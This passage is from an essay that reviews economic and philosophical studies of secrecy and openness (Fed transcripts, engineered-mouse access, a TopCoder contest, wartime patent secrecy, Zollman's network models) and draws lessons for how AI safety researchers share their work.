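Members gave longer speeches and questioned each other less, much as Greenspan had predicted. Newer members brought more figures and a wider range of topics to the economic discussion, which suggests they prepared more thoroughly. In the policy discussion, they spoke less often, kept to fewer topics, and became less likely than veterans to disagree with Greenspan.

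The evidence is weaker for dissent than for questions and speeches. Meade and Stasavage found less dissent across the committee, but Hansen and colleagues found no significant change in the average, only a small shift between newer members and veterans. When Hansen and colleagues applied their own method to Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent, the result was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

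The evidence for better preparation is also open to some doubt. As a check, Hansen and colleagues repeated their analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990. If the method was sound, this should have shown no effects, and they found only one significant effect, on a measure that had not changed for newer members in the real comparison. But the false date also produced an estimate of +47.5% for newer members' use of numbers in the economic discussion, almost the same as the real one, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The growing use of numbers may therefore be partly due to chance or an earlier trend. The wider range of topics is better evidence of preparation, because it did not appear in the check.

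Hansen and colleagues weighed the better preparation against the greater conformity by measuring members' influence on later discussion. They reasoned that if a member says something informative, colleagues will talk about the same topics later. After 1993, newer members' topics became better predictors of what others, including Greenspan, discussed at the next meeting. The economists concluded that the gain from preparation was probably larger than the loss from conformity. However, newer members would also score well on this measure if they had become better at guessing what already interested Greenspan. The economists acknowledged that their result does not show that interest-rate decisions improved.

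Publication might also have moved some frank talk out of the meetings, the same problem that Charnock and colleagues foresaw with evaluators who can read a company's internal messages. A former governor recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor privately in the week before a meeting to explain which policy he favoured. Such private talks probably don't account for the Fed results, because the results became stronger when the economists studied only the regional presidents, whom Greenspan did not visit in this way.

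The committee resembles a circle of AI safety researchers in some respects. Its members were specialists who met repeatedly to discuss questions nobody could answer with certainty, and the junior ones had more reason to be careful. A former president of the St. Louis Fed said that a young, career-minded colleague with "a family to feed" tended to oppose the governors more moderately. Wei Dai described similar caution among newcomers to private drafts, which suggests that junior people may hold back in closed groups as well as in public.

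The Fed studies probably understate how much immediate publicity would discourage AI researchers from speaking. Fed committee members had to attend the meetings and give their opinions, while an AI researcher who dislikes publicity can stay off the forums. The Fed also published its transcripts after five years, by which time a member might have left, whereas an employee who criticises an AI company online may hear from a manager the same day.

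Hansen and colleagues cite theories in which publicity makes experts who are unsure of their own ability conform, while those who know how good they are exaggerate their differences to look clever. At the Fed, newer members conformed. On a forum that rewards original arguments, the wish to look clever might produce too much disagreement.

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee debates freely on the first day of a meeting, and on the second, members read prepared statements explaining their positions. In 2015, the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues thought this would keep members under pressure to prepare without inhibiting the debate.

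An AI safety meeting could copy this by letting participants argue in private and then asking each to publish a signed explanation of their conclusion. Readers would see who disagreed and why, which a joint statement would not show, and nobody would have to debate knowing that a transcript would be published, as the participants in MIRI's published debates did. Arguments that changed people's minds early in the meeting would still go unpublished unless someone chose to repeat them.

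### Access to engineered mice

Biologists often study disease in genetically engineered mice. Until the late 1990s, intellectual property restrictions made some of these mice costly for academics to use. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then reached agreements that lowered the cost for certain kinds. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) matched engineered mice with particular scientific papers and compared how later research changed for mice that the agreements covered and mice that they did not.

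Suppose the covered mice led to 10 papers a year before the agreements and 16 afterwards, while the number from the other mice rose from 10 to 12. The estimated effect would be four papers a year, because growth in the field would presumably have added two of the six extra papers anyway.

Murray and colleagues found that follow-on research increased significantly, and that the increase came largely from people exploring more diverse lines of research. *Of Mice and Academics* also reports that more new researchers entered the field, and that laboratories did not create fewer new mice. This last result answers a common argument for strong restrictions, that people will put less effort into making something if everyone else can use it cheaply. In a 2008 draft, the economists had argued that openness can even encourage more of the original research.

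The mouse research is good evidence that restricting access to a research tool can narrow what a field studies. In AI safety, the most similar tools are those that only a company can provide, such as an unreleased model or a record of its unedited reasoning. An outside researcher who can use only the finished product may have to give up an experiment that an employee could run in an hour. If the same pattern holds in AI safety, wider access would bring in people with new questions, as well as more people working on the existing ones.

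The mouse study is much weaker evidence about private discussion. Biologists could already read about the restricted mice, so the agreements gave them mice to work with rather than access to anyone's unfinished ideas. These findings are all consistent with MIRI's private discussions having either widened or narrowed its research.

The economists also had little reason to treat a new line of mouse research as dangerous. Newcomers given access to an AI model may find better safeguards or ways around them. More diverse research is still a benefit, but whoever grants access has to consider whether some of it could be dangerous.

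### A contest with early and late disclosure

In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested what happens when people can see each other's unfinished work. They ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems for prizes. Researchers at Harvard Medical School supplied the problem, which was to write a program that could quickly and accurately identify the gene segments making up a large number of genetic sequences. A computer scored every submission.

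The 733 people who signed up came from 69 countries, and a little under half were professionals. Boudreau and Lakhani sorted them by skill and randomly divided them into three nearly equal groups. In the closed group, participants could see each other's scores but not each other's code. In the open group, everyone could read the full code of every submission as soon as it arrived. The third group followed the closed rules for one week and the open rules for the next.

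| Result | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (100 is the highest anyone reached) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Final score that a tenth of participants beat | 47 | 61 | 94 |

Openness reduced effort but improved the best results. Participants in the open group reported working about 10 hours each, compared with 14 in the closed group. Nearly all of them read other people's programs, and those who did opened 34 on average. Their scores then rose together, staying close to the best score so far. In the closed group, scores ranged from high to low throughout the two weeks because people kept trying approaches that someone else had already found worked badly.

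To count approaches, three experts identified ten basic techniques and recorded which combination each program used. The open group tried 30% fewer combinations and concentrated its submissions on a smaller number of them. Some of this is to be expected, because the open group submitted less than a third as many programs. It tried more combinations per submission, about one for every five programs compared with one for every twelve. Boudreau and Lakhani still thought people had converged, partly because every program in the open group used an approach from the better half of those tried in the whole contest.

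The open group's prize rules also differed. Half of the money went to people whose earlier programs the winners said they had used, so the highest scorers received only half as much for their own results. This may have discouraged some people from entering, even if they did not mind others reading their code.

The main weakness is that Boudreau and Lakhani tested each set of rules on only one group, because they wanted groups large enough for people to influence each other as they would in a real field. A single brilliant programmer in the open group could have lifted everyone's scores. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because the third group's participation, range of approaches and best score all fell between those of the other two.

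Some AI safety work resembles this contest. If several teams are building a filter to detect requests for help with a biological weapon, they can test each version on the same requests and copy whichever catches the most. Early sharing would probably help them, as long as the test resembles real misuse and the code does not help attackers.

Programmers in the contest who copied the leader were copying a solution that an automatic score had shown to work. Research on how to control systems far more capable than today's has no such score, so Alignment Forum readers who follow the post with the most karma know only that other readers liked it. Boudreau and Lakhani warned that early disclosure could lock people into a poor approach when there are many possible solutions and the best is hard to find. The researcher who left the forums to avoid drifting towards "LW average taste" had much the same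 worry.

The third group's rules look attractive for this kind of work. Its members tried almost as many approaches as the closed group, and their best score was better after only one week of sharing. Invited drafts already give researchers some time to develop an idea before the public sees it. However, everybody's work in the contest became visible on a set date, while many private drafts are never made public.

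### Secrecy orders on wartime patents

In the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, including work on radar, codes and synthetic materials. An inventor who received an order could not appeal, got no patent while the order lasted, and risked up to two years in prison for disobeying. Officials from four agencies reviewed the applications. Any one agency could trigger an order, but all four had to agree before the patent office lifted it, so secrecy was easier to impose than to remove, as under Conjecture's policy. The office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders at once in November 1945.

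Gross (2022) found in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that firms were more likely to stop patenting in a field after the war if a larger share of their wartime applications in that field had been made secret. The difference lasted until at least 1960, long after the secrecy orders had ended. Small firms and firms without government research contracts accounted for most of it. Some firms stopped patenting altogether for a time.

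Gross also compared secret patents with each other to test whether secrecy discouraged other people from building on an invention. Comparing them with ordinary patents would have been misleading, because officials had picked out the important inventions for secrecy. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as others of the same type and year. The secret patents differed in how long they were held back. A secrecy order typically delayed a patent by about two and a half years if the application was from 1940 or 1941, but hardly at all if it was from 1945.

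The patents that had stayed secret for longer received fewer citations. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which draws on an earlier draft of the study, reports a 15% difference between secret patents filed in 1945 and those filed in 1940. Patent examiners, not inventors, added most citations at the time, so the figure does not directly measure which patents inventors had read. It indicates how many closely related inventions came later, and Gross concluded that the country had lost a generation of these inventions because of secrecy.

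The orders also kept products off the market. Gross searched catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 they were about as common as terms from the other patents.

However, secrecy worked as the government intended. New words from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until the war ended. This suggests that few inventors leaked their work, though enemy engineers may have developed the same ideas independently.

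A secrecy order took away the chance both to tell others about an invention and to profit from it. A small firm may have left radar because it could not sell its work, rather than because it had to keep the work secret. Firms may also have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thought this less likely because large firms, which are usually better placed to rely on trade secrets, changed their behaviour less than small firms.

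AI companies mostly choose their own secrets and can make money from them, so they have less reason than these firms to abandon a secret subject. But their researchers get no public credit for work they can't publish, and may move to a subject with easier rules, or to another employer, as Nicholas Carlini did. If the wartime pattern holds, some of those who change subject will not return when the rules relax.

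MIRI was more like a wartime firm with a government contract, because it had a large donor that did not need to see published results. It continued its secret research until the results were disappointing. Secrecy may therefore have a much smaller effect on what people study when somebody will pay for the work anyway. If MIRI had produced useful results, secrecy would still have kept outsiders from building on them.

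### Why isolated groups can help

In the mouse study, easier access led to more varied research, but in the contest, the closed group tried a wider range of approaches. The philosopher Kevin Zollman offered an explanation for the contest's pattern in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). He simulated scientists choosing between two methods, one slightly better than the other. In each round, every scientist uses the method that currently seems best and sees the results of some or all colleagues. Zollman found that groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results settled on a method faster, but more often chose the worse one.

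This happens because the whole group sees the same unlucky results at once. If everyone gives up on the better method, nobody collects more evidence about it, and the mistake becomes permanent. Zollman later used research on stomach ulcers as an example. A large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers stopped considering bacteria as a cause until the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria can cause ulcers.

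A small calculation shows the same effect. Suppose an old method succeeds 50% of the time and a new one 60% of the time, but nobody knows the new method's success rate. Three groups each try the new method 10 times and drop it if fewer than five trials succeed.

If the groups work in isolation, each has about a 17% chance of seeing four successes or fewer. The chance that all three drop the better method is 0.17³, or about 0.5%. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.83³, or about 42%.

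If the three groups pool their results, they have 30 trials and drop the method if fewer than 15 succeed. This happens about 10% of the time, and then all three drop it. Sharing makes it about twenty times as likely that no group is left using the better method.

However, any particular group makes the mistake more often on its own (17% of the time) than when it shares (10%). An isolated group that has gone back to the old method also stops learning about the new one, so it can stay wrong for years while another group is succeeding.

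The groups could avoid much of this harm by comparing results later. If one group keeps using the new method for another 100 trials, the chance that fewer than half succeed is less than 2%, so it will almost certainly have good evidence to show the others. Isolation helps at the start, when every group's evidence is poor, but does more harm the longer it lasts.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied to Zollman in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They ran his model under a wider range of conditions and found that limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard to learn about, with two nearly equal methods, few scientists and few trials per round. In easier conditions, groups that shared everything were about as reliable and reached the answer sooner.

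The three groups illustrate this too. If the new method succeeds 80% of the time, the chance that pooled results mislead everyone falls to about one in 19,000. Isolating the groups can hardly improve on that, and it leaves a 2% chance that at least one of them will drop the method and keep using a much worse one.

Much alignment research seems closer to Zollman's hard conditions. Only a few teams work on each approach, experiments that could decide between approaches are rare, and one discouraging result may put off everyone who reads it. This is some reason to fund several groups that do not follow each other's work too closely, as long as they eventually compare results. John Maxwell had made MIRI a similar proposal, which also needed someone to compare the results.

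The model leaves out several things that matter in AI safety. Its scientists always know whether a trial succeeded, while alignment researchers often disagree about what success would look like. The model's scientists also report every result honestly, so it can't show whether privacy makes people more candid.

The 0.5% chance that every group drops the better approach also assumes that isolated groups have independent luck. AI safety teams that never exchange documents may still share a blind spot because they learned the subject from the same forum posts. The chance that they all drop the better approach would then be much higher.
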